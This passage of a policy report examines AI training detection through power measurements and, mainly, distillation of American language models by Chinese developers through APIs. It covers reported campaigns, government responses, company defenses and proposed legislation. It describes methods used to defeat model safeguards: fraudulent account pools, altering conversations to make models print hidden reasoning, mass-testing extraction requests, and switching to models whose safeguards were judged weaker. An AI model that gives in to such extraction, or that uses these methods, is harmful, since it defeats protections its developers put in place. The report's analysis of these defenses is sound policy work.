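| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip readings, once a second | 98.2% accuracy, 3.1% false alarms | 43–87% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One chip's power cables, 10 million times a second | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility power | At least 96% detected, 1% false alarms | At least 87% detected over a day, 0.1% false alarms |

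These are strong results, but even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false when few jobs are training. Suppose a provider runs Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training. The classifier detects 98.9% of training jobs, so it would find about 99 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 303 of the other 9,900, so about three out of four alarms would be false. Kimpson and colleagues' method has a similar problem over short periods. It examines five minutes at a time, and a 1% error rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a site that does no large-scale training, so they also calculated a much stricter error rate for a full day.

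A provider can avoid many false alarms by checking only customers with thousands of chips. Heim and colleagues suggest asking those customers to declare what they are using the chips for, then using the classifier to look for contradictions. The provider would ask a flagged customer a follow-up question before anyone reported it.

Disguising a job also slows training or requires more computing. The four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. In small training experiments, the only strategy that defeated Kimpson and colleagues' method required 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model. These burdens would matter to a developer that rents chips because it cannot get enough of them.

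Which measurement is useful depends on whether the government trusts the provider. An honest provider can read the counters on its own chips, and an ordinary tenant cannot easily alter them. But the US government suspects some providers, as in the Megaspeed case. Because a provider controls the machines, it could report false readings or replay old ones, so an inspector would need tamper-resistant chips or a separate meter. A meter on the building's power supply would be easier to install than a probe on every chip, but other work with a regular cycle can produce readings similar to those from training.

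These classifiers would have been most useful for the training reports in the 2024 proposal. The November threshold covers both training and running models, so an operator can apply it without telling the two apart. For the exemption, the operator has to distinguish recommenders from language models, and detecting training is not enough because both are trained. The 2022 results suggest that this distinction may be possible, at least under controlled conditions. But power measurements cannot show whether a language model will be used for commerce or weapons research.

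Even with a good classifier, a provider cannot tell that a customer has split a job among several providers. Egan and Heim proposed that providers share information, but noted that US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concluded that work on identity checks and monitoring was moving too slowly to address this risk. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Those models are far smaller than frontier models, but if the methods keep improving, monitoring individual data centers will become less informative.

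### Privacy and confidentiality

Companies that train models on rented chips keep valuable secrets on the provider's machines, and Egan and Heim expected them to resist any monitoring that exposed those secrets. They compared the conflict to the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple. They proposed starting with what a provider already learns from an order, such as the number of chips, how they are connected and how long the customer rents them.

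Measurements more detailed than billing records carry greater privacy and security risks. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, and to reconstruct users' text. A probe installed to detect training could therefore also help someone steal the model. Coarser measurements should reduce the danger. Rahman and Tajdari took only one set of readings per second and never looked at the customer's files. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well with 1/256 as many measurements, so an inspector might not need the most revealing recordings.

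Identity checks raise a different privacy problem because they involve personal details about owners and directors. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection that such checks are incompatible with privacy rules. It also questions whether monitoring the content of customers' work on the necessary scale would be legal and commercially viable for providers. Supporters can reply that providers already collect names, bank details and sometimes identity documents, and that a scheme for very large clusters would affect few people. This reply is less convincing for the 2024 proposal, which would have covered someone renting a single small server.

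Foreign governments also have reasons to object. Lawfare warned in 2024 that allies as well as adversaries might worry about privacy, dependence on American technology companies and the reach of US law. These worries would grow under a scheme like the one in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), in which providers log all access and usage under verified identities and regulators inspect the logs. A European company might not want an American agency to know when it trains its models and how much computing it uses, even if the agency never sees the models. Heim and colleagues suggest common international standards, which would also make it harder for customers to move to countries with weaker checks.

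Heim and colleagues think developers could extend the security feature that isolates a customer's work on chips such as the H100, so that the customer could prove one fact about a job, such as which training data it used, without revealing anything else. A company might use a similar proof to show that a cluster runs only its approved recommender system. The protected hardware exists, but the methods for proving such facts still need development.

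## How foreign developers use American models through APIs

A developer that cannot buy or rent advanced chips can still pay for answers from an American model that runs on them, then train its own model on those answers. This practice, called distillation, gives a competitor some of the American model's abilities. It makes model APIs a second gap in the restrictions on remote access. The November rule probably does not cover ordinary API customers. American companies have had to rely largely on their own terms of service and technical defenses to prevent distillation.

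### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. AI companies routinely use this technique on their own models to make smaller ones that cost less to run.

A developer starts by collecting prompts that require the skills it wants its model to learn, such as fixing bugs or solving math problems. It sends them to the teacher model and saves the replies. The most valuable part of a reply is often the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A student model learns very little from the answer to an algebra problem alone, because the method it could reuse is in the worked solution.

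The developer then throws out bad replies, for example by running the code to see if it works, and trains the student on the rest. For a prompt x and a teacher's reply made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the reply so far. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to produce the teacher's text. A company distilling its own model can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to all the tokens it did not choose. An API customer usually gets only the text, so it needs more examples to teach the student the same thing.

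The teacher model can also grade the student model's work. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts many tasks, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Anthropic's model Claude to grade answers for this purpose.

### What a campaign costs

Suppose a developer sends a million prompts to an American model and gets back an average of 4,000 tokens, including the reasoning. That is 4 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, they cost $100,000. The developer uses them to train a student with 70 billion parameters, the same size as the model in the earlier example:

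6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ operations

The table compares this with training the 70-billion-parameter model from scratch. It assumes that H100s run at 40% of their 16-bit speed and rent for $2 an hour, the price implied by the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3.

| | Training from scratch | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 15 trillion | 4 billion |
| Operations | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²¹ |
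| H100 chip-hours | 4.4 million | 1,180 |
| Chip rental | $8.8 million | $2,400 |
| Teacher's outputs | None | $100,000 |

Distillation is about 86 times cheaper here, but the two columns cover different work. The student has to be a capable model before distillation starts, so someone must already have paid most of the costs in the first column. The student's developer saves mainly on the training that comes afterward. For example, paying people $50 per solution to write a million worked solutions would cost $50 million. The student's developer also avoids many failed experiments, because the teacher's developer has already found out which training methods work.

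### The first allegations

In early 2025, around the release of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, OpenAI began accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models. Just Security traces the suspicion to 2024, when Microsoft security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. After R1 came out, White House AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

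The researchers observed a large flow of data. Others inferred that DeepSeek was behind it and had used the data to train R1. The inference was plausible, but outsiders had little way to verify it.

More detailed accusations followed in February 2026, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that distillers had targeted their models. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack with 100,000 queries to its Gemini model; Anthropic reported far larger numbers.

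### The campaigns Anthropic reported

In February 2026, Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its reply) with Claude. In June, the company told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had generated over 28.8 million more exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

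Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) added more companies and much higher counts.

| Developer | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days |
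| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total. This excludes the June figure for Alibaba, which overlaps with the September one. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account, which is one every 100 seconds around the clock.

Anthropic found that Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's replies as if they came from its own Kimi model. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One of these customers, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. The user believed the data was going to a Chinese company and didn't know that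 Moonshot was sending it to Anthropic.

DeepSeek did something similar with selected requests from people using coding tools. Xiaomi, better known for phones, answered its customers with its own model but later replayed their sessions through Claude. A seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts from data vendors, so it could train on Claude's replies without opening an account.

Anthropic could see the traffic directly because it ran on Anthropic's own service. To work out who was behind it, the company used internet addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. In February it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. This is good evidence, but an account does not always belong to one developer. Some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried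 requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

It is harder for Anthropic to know how the replies were used. It says Alibaba used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and the format of the requests, which made Claude write its reasoning between tags, fits that purpose well. Anthropic could see more of SenseTime's work than usual because SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. Some of Anthropic's other conclusions are educated guesses. For example, it suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of its own model to collect more conversations.

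The totals also include work other than copying answers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, which gives it a reason to publicize the largest numbers.

### The September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and called distillation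 the "critical core" of the companies' development work.

The agencies listed which models each company had used and for what. They said, for instance, that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. This detail suggests that they had good sources, but the dates in the part about DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies said that DeepSeek had distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the models they listed include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek first released V3 and R1 before most of the listed models existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1.

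They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data. But that figure covered only the chip rental for V3's final training run. At $25 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would have added just $250,000. If the agencies are right about the distillation, the figure also leaves out a much larger cost, the research that American companies paid for.

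The claim that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns is weaker. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies inferred this awareness and presented no direct evidence of state direction. The advisory also relies partly on the companies' reports. According to SecureWorld, it draws on industry disclosures about networks of fake accounts, and it describes MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours, a detail Anthropic had published in February.

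### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. A spokesperson said the allegations were groundless and had no legal basis, and called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

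The ministry is right about the technique, as the American agencies had conceded. The agencies complained about fake accounts and broken terms of service, which the ministry's reply, as Chen and Li report it, did not address. That difference also weakens the charge of a double standard. The ministry had said in July that many American companies distill Chinese models, but several Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so using those models doesn't require a false identity.

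Chen and Li also complain that the advisory provided no evidence. The complaint is partly fair, because the agencies published detailed findings but not the records behind them.

American officials had already raised the issue in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, the Commerce Department warned Chinese regulators that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against such theft but made no firm commitments, a US official told Reuters.

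### What Chinese documents describe

In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), is useful because its evidence comes from Chinese sources rather than American companies or agencies.

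One of the papers describes a small project. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

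In these papers, Chinese researchers report training models on the outputs of American models. The papers do not show that anyone used fake accounts, and open publication suggests that the researchers saw nothing shameful in training on those outputs. Reuters inferred a wider shift from the other documents, which show companies selling software to automate distillation and hiring people to prepare the data. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instructions to distill American models.

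### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Other American assessments are more modest. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in an April 2026 memo that distillers could not replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also argued that the distilled models' abilities might not last as companies got better at detecting and stopping distillation (quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*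 (2026)).

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits of distillation vary widely. A developer with no training process for a particular skill can improve enormously by collecting some data from the best model in that area. But the article describes most distillation as fairly benign data processing, in which a developer uses many tokens from an American model to refine material it already has.

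The number of exchanges measures how much data a developer collected, not how much its model improved. Anthropic found in its own tests that distillation can bring significant gains in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The campaigns therefore likely helped the Chinese models, but measuring how much would require training the same models without the American data.

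It therefore seems safer to conclude that distillation was only one factor in Chinese developers' progress. It can explain quick gains in particular skills, but the developers still needed strong base models and the engineering skill to train them. Both accounts could also be partly true if the developers built those models largely on their own and then relied on American outputs for the last few months' worth of progress.

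Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a developer needs advanced chips to distill at scale. The illustration above supports this only in part. The American company's chips generate the teacher's replies, and the student's developer needs very little computing to train on 4 billion tokens. Chip controls have more effect on the student's earlier training and on reinforcement learning, which can take far more computing than copying replies.

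### Countries and owners the companies refuse

The American companies' first defense is to refuse certain customers. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and also treats Russia and Iran as unsupported countries.

A block based on location does not stop a Chinese company with an office in Singapore. Anthropic closed this gap in September 2025 by excluding companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever they operate. The rule resembles the headquarters test for chips and would exclude Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex. But it is a condition in a private contract, so a company that breaks it risks having its account closed and perhaps being sued, not a government penalty. Some lawmakers want to make such bans compulsory.

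These rules stop companies that obey them or have too much to lose by lying. They also keep developers from signing a large, open contract, which would be cheaper and more reliable than managing thousands of accounts. They have been much less effective against developers willing to use resellers and false identities, as the exchange counts show.

They also exclude many people who have nothing to do with distillation. A student in Shanghai cannot use Claude for homework, and a European manufacturer with a Chinese majority owner cannot use it for customer service. Some of these users turn to unofficial resellers, which gives the resellers more business and makes it easier for distillers to hide among ordinary customers.

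### Identity checks

Anthropic can require customers to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and customers that fail lose their accounts. The company has also tightened checks on its programs for students, security researchers and startups, which people had exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts.

The checks make it more expensive to replace a banned account. They work less well when a reseller has stolen the login details of a real customer, who may already have passed the checks. The main effects on honest users are inconvenience and some loss of privacy, probably felt most by people whose connections look suspicious, such as travelers.

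Account bans alone have not stopped large campaigns. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to another pool.

### Hiding the reasoning

Companies can also make the replies less useful for training. Claude now shows customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic measured the difference by training two student models on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

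A loss of 8.6 percentage points is substantial, but the second student is still good at the task. Summaries therefore reduce a distiller's gains but don't eliminate them. They also prevent honest users from following every step when they want to know why Claude made a mistake.

Several developers found ways to make Claude reveal the hidden text. One tested more than 12,000 different requests, most of which failed, and then built a larger campaign on those that worked.

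### The defenses of October 2026

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic described newer defenses, most of them aimed at protecting its models' reasoning. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), it estimated that these defenses had reduced the data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the equivalent claim that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

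Anthropic's API sends the customer Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue its work. Distillers often altered the earlier conversation to trick Claude into printing the reasoning, so the API now rejects a request if anything before the reasoning has changed. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that this check first applied only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, where the company saw the most abuse, but covers every account on the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

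Honest developers also edit conversations, usually to shorten them or change the tools that Claude can use. They now have to either adapt their software or drop the reasoning. Without the reasoning, Claude may use many more tokens, which costs the developers more.

On several Claude models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can send it back for the model to read. This stops distillers from moving saved conversations to a new account after a ban. It also directly benefits ordinary users, which defenses against distillation rarely do, by preventing a leaked transcript from exposing private information in the reasoning. Someone who switches accounts halfway through a job may get a slower reply.

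Anthropic also uses classifiers, programs that detect and block attempts to extract a model's reasoning. 许 reports a false alarm rate below 0.1%, or fewer than 1,000 wrongly blocked requests per million honest ones. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by classifiers with false alarm rates this low, because distillers could otherwise keep trying for free. An honest customer who triggers a false alarm pays for a reply they never get. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning also face lower usage limits.

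The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack. It says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing to sell distillers trillions of tokens. At the $25 per million output tokens assumed earlier, each trillion output tokens would be worth $25 million, though companies charge less for prompt tokens.

The estimated reduction is impressive if it is right, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and the company called the evidence early. The remaining extraction could also be enough to be useful. If a campaign the size of Alibaba's at its peak lost 99% of its exchanges, it would still collect 30,000 a day, or a million in about a month. If it lost 90%, it would collect a million in less than four days.

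Another defense the three US agencies recommend is giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. A distiller that does not know it has been caught will not change its methods and may train its student model on poor data. But companies will sometimes suspect the wrong customers, who may never find out that they are getting slightly worse code and so may not complain as a blocked customer could. SecureWorld warns that honest heavy users may now wonder if their answers are being degraded.

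### Distillers can switch to another model

A developer that cannot get what it wants from one model can try another. Zhipu first targeted the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Fable model, then gave up because of its safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

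One company's defenses therefore protect its own models better than they protect the American lead. The agencies want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to share information about suspicious accounts, which would help with campaigns spread over several services. But SecureWorld notes that competing companies have no established system for this, and the advisory does not specify who should run one or how the law would protect participants. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, was already pessimistic in July, before Anthropic announced its October defenses.

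API defenses cannot prevent developers from distilling models whose weights are public. The advisory lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI published that model's weights in August 2025, so Moonshot could have run it on its own machines without opening an account.

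## Proposals to bar adversaries from frontier model APIs by law

US law does not generally stop a Chinese company from using an American model through its API. The main exceptions are sanctions on particular parties and the rule against Americans supporting foreign weapons programs or Chinese military intelligence. Model companies impose broader bans themselves. Since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, members of Congress and the White House have proposed government penalties. Most of the proposals would punish foreign companies for distilling American models, and few would bar Chinese customers from using them.

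### The Hawley bill

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, S. 321, nine days after R1 came out. The bill would ban exports of AI technology and intellectual property to China, and imports from China, starting 180 days after it became law. The Commerce Department would write the rules. The bill would also forbid Americans to do AI research or development in China, or with or for a Chinese company, university or government body. A company that broke this research ban could be fined $100 million and would lose its federal contracts and licenses.

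The export ban has no clause on APIs, so its effect on them depends on two definitions. "Technology" includes a cloud computing service supplied to run AI, which describes a hosted model fairly well. But "export" has the same meaning as in ECRA, and BIS has long held that using software on someone else's server is not an export. The research ban might apply more directly. An American company that sold API access to DeepSeek, knowing DeepSeek would train a model on the replies, could be aiding Chinese AI development.

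Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, warned that the bill could harm American technology more than protect it. They have good reason to worry. The bill's definition of AI includes any automated system that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which could describe a spreadsheet, and its import ban would probably also stop Americans from downloading R1. LegiScan's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action since the Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee.

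### The House China committee's reports

The House Select Committee on China investigated DeepSeek and published *DeepSeek Unmasked* in April 2025. In *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee said DeepSeek had trained its model with material unlawfully obtained from American models. The report itself was slightly more cautious, calling unlawful distillation "highly likely", according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*.

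The committee recommended that the White House restrict exports of AI models to China, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025). Such restrictions might not have prevented the distillation the committee complained about, because under BIS's usual interpretation, sending a model's weights to China is an export but answering a Chinese customer's prompt is not.

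A year later, in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), the House Select Committee on China complained that Chinese firms could still use advanced Western models through APIs hosted abroad. It recommended treating remote access to controlled computing "or model capability as functionally equivalent to an export". But the two steps it then asked Congress to take were about chips: directing BIS to require licenses for cloud access to them, and passing the Remote Access Security Act, whose House version probably covers hosted models too.

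The House Select Committee on China wanted BIS and the Justice Department to respond to distillation by treating model extraction as industrial espionage. It conceded that existing law does not clearly cover everything it described as stealing. Its recommendations have no legal force unless Congress or an agency adopts them.

### The two distillation bills

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Michigan Republicans, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, H.R. 8283, on April 15, 2026. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models. The government would publish their names and consider penalties. It would also have to find out who runs the networks of fake accounts.

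On August 5, U.S. Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), S. 5252, with Tim Scott and Catherine Cortez Masto. The BLADE Act copies most of the House bill's definitions but has much stricter penalties.

| | House bill | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Officials vote on whether to add a company | BIS must add it |
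| Attacks before the first assessment | Not covered by the vote | Covered |
| Freezing a company's property | President may do it | President must do it |
| Waiver | None | If the president certifies that it is in the national interest |
| Last major step | Committee approval, 43 to 0, April 2026 | Referral to the Banking Committee, August 2026 |

As introduced, the House bill requires a vote only on companies the government catches distilling after it finishes its first assessment. DeepSeek could therefore appear on the public list for its 2026 campaigns without facing a vote, unless the government caught it again. The vote is also due 30 days after the assessment, so there might be few new cases to vote on.

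*Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026) says the Senate bill would "authorize" export controls and financial sanctions, but the bill's text requires both unless the president issues a waiver.

Neither bill would require an American company to turn away Chinese customers in general. A Chinese bank that used Claude to summarize documents would not be carrying out an extraction attack, even if it had broken Anthropic's rules to get an account.

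On November 15, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the House bill. Scott, who chairs the committee that has to consider the BLADE Act, supports it. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless they become law first.

### Who could be punished

Under both bills, an extraction attack is an unauthorized attempt to copy a closed model's abilities into another model. It must also involve getting around access controls, using false or unauthorized credentials, or breaking terms of service that specifically prohibit training other models on the outputs. Officials can infer the purpose from evidence such as the number of prompts, the use of coordinated accounts and the release date of a rival model.

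The part about terms of service is broad. Both bills cover any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, including people outside China and Russia. Suppose a startup in Paris opens a Claude account in its own name, pays for its usage and trains a small model on the replies, in breach of its contract. If the government identified the startup under the BLADE Act, BIS would have to put it on the Entity List and the president would have to freeze its American property, unless the president waived the penalties. An American startup that did the same would face no penalty under the bill. The model's owner could also change who is at risk by rewriting its terms of service.

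Some distillation also helps researchers who have no plan to compete with the model's owner. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators that academics commonly distill commercial models and that people largely regard this as legitimate (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage such research. Congress could penalize only distillation above a minimum scale, or only companies that used false identities.

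The bills cover account resellers more narrowly. They apply to a reseller in Shanghai that knowingly sells Claude accounts to people whom Anthropic excludes because of their location. The BLADE Act would require the president to freeze that reseller's American property even if its only customers were students using Claude for homework. But the bills would not cover a Singaporean-owned reseller in Singapore that supplied DeepSeek, as long as it did not take direction from a Chinese company or distill anything itself. This gap seems like a mistake, given how much distillers rely on resellers.

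### White House statements

The White House has threatened penalties but has not announced a ban. On April 23, 2026, the day after the House committee approved the distillation bill, science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it, he committed the administration to sharing information with American AI companies, developing best practices against distillation and exploring ways to hold foreign distillers accountable.

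IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* welcomed the memo but found that it did not specify which legal powers the government would use or how it would enforce them, and did not connect distillation to chip access. In July, a top White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). The accusation increased pressure on Moonshot but did not make it illegal for the company to use an American API.

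The latest congressional proposal is an even milder bipartisan bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on countering distillation, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. The guidance could help smaller companies that cannot afford Anthropic's defenses, but it would not bar anyone from an API.

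### No company listed for distillation

By early December 2026, BIS did not appear to have put any company on the Entity List for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no such listing as of mid-October, five weeks after the security agencies publicly accused six companies. The November additions included Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, but BIS based them on the risk of chip diversion.

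DeepSeek had come close to being blacklisted for a different reason, its alleged contributions to China's military and intelligence services, according to Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*. An interagency panel approved adding it and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

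This suggests that diplomacy has been a bigger obstacle than the law. BIS can already list a company whose activities it considers contrary to national security or foreign policy. The House bill would add a deadline, but officials could still vote no. The BLADE Act would remove that choice unless the president issued a waiver.

### Why the control on model weights did not cover APIs

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer than any earlier export control to restricting AI models themselves. BIS created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company would have needed a license to send those weights to most of the world. The rule did not cover published weights or the weights of closed models less capable than the best published model.

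The classification applied to the weights as technology, and an API customer never receives the weights. If an American company had copied a controlled model's weights to a data center in Brazil to serve customers there, the copying would have been an export. Answering those customers' prompts from a server in Virginia would not have exported the weights, which is consistent with BIS's 2014 opinion on hosted software.

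The distinction made some sense, because a provider can close an API account but cannot take back weights. But the rule did not address distillation, which lets a customer keep some of the model's abilities without ever having the weights.

BIS never enforced this control and formally removed it through the November 2026 rule, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS can still restrict a transfer of unpublished weights based on who will receive them or how they will be used. It no longer has a control designed for the weights of the most powerful closed models, and it has none designed for access to those models through an API.

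### Four ways to restrict API access

The government could require an export license for API access, put distillers on the Entity List, impose financial sanctions, or make model companies identify their customers. These methods would have very different effects on an American company that sells API access.

| Method | Would it ban API sales to a Chinese developer? | Does it need a new law? |
|---|---|---|
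| Export license for API use | Yes, unless BIS granted a license | Probably |
| Entity List | Not by itself | No |
| Sanctions under IEEPA | Yes, with an exception for some information | No |
| Identity checks | No | A law or a new executive order |

**An export license for API use.** Congress could let BIS control the use of hosted models, as the House version of the Remote Access Security Act probably would. BIS could then require a license before an American company served any customer with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. This would turn the companies' own bans into law and extend them to companies that have none, so a customer barred by one company could not switch to a less strict one.

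Without Congress, BIS would have to stretch the word "export" in a way that could affect a great many ordinary online services.

The **Entity List** is the penalty lawmakers mention most often, but it is poorly suited to stopping API access. A listing restricts sending the listed party items subject to the EAR. If using a hosted model is not an export, OpenAI could lawfully sell API access to a listed company, as long as it sent no controlled software or technical information.

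A listing would still cut the company off from many American products, including some it can now buy without a license. IAPS argued in March that cloud providers and chip dealers would also see it as a risky customer. FDD Action (2026) supports the House bill partly because distillation lets Chinese companies get around the chip controls. On that view, it makes sense to punish distillers by restricting their hardware. But a listing would not stop American companies from selling them API access.

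**Financial sanctions.** Under IEEPA, the president can freeze a foreign company's American property and prohibit Americans from dealing with it. That would generally make it illegal to sell the company API access, rent it servers or accept its payments. Just Security proposes combining a new sanctions order with the Entity List and a separate list that restricts American investment in Chinese military companies. The government would start with milder penalties and escalate.

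The effect of sanctions would depend heavily on the target. Freezing Alibaba's property would be a drastic step because the company has American investors and a large international business. DeepSeek has much less to lose abroad. Any administration would therefore have a reason to avoid sanctioning the companies that sanctions would hurt most, since punishing them would also cause the most trouble with Beijing.

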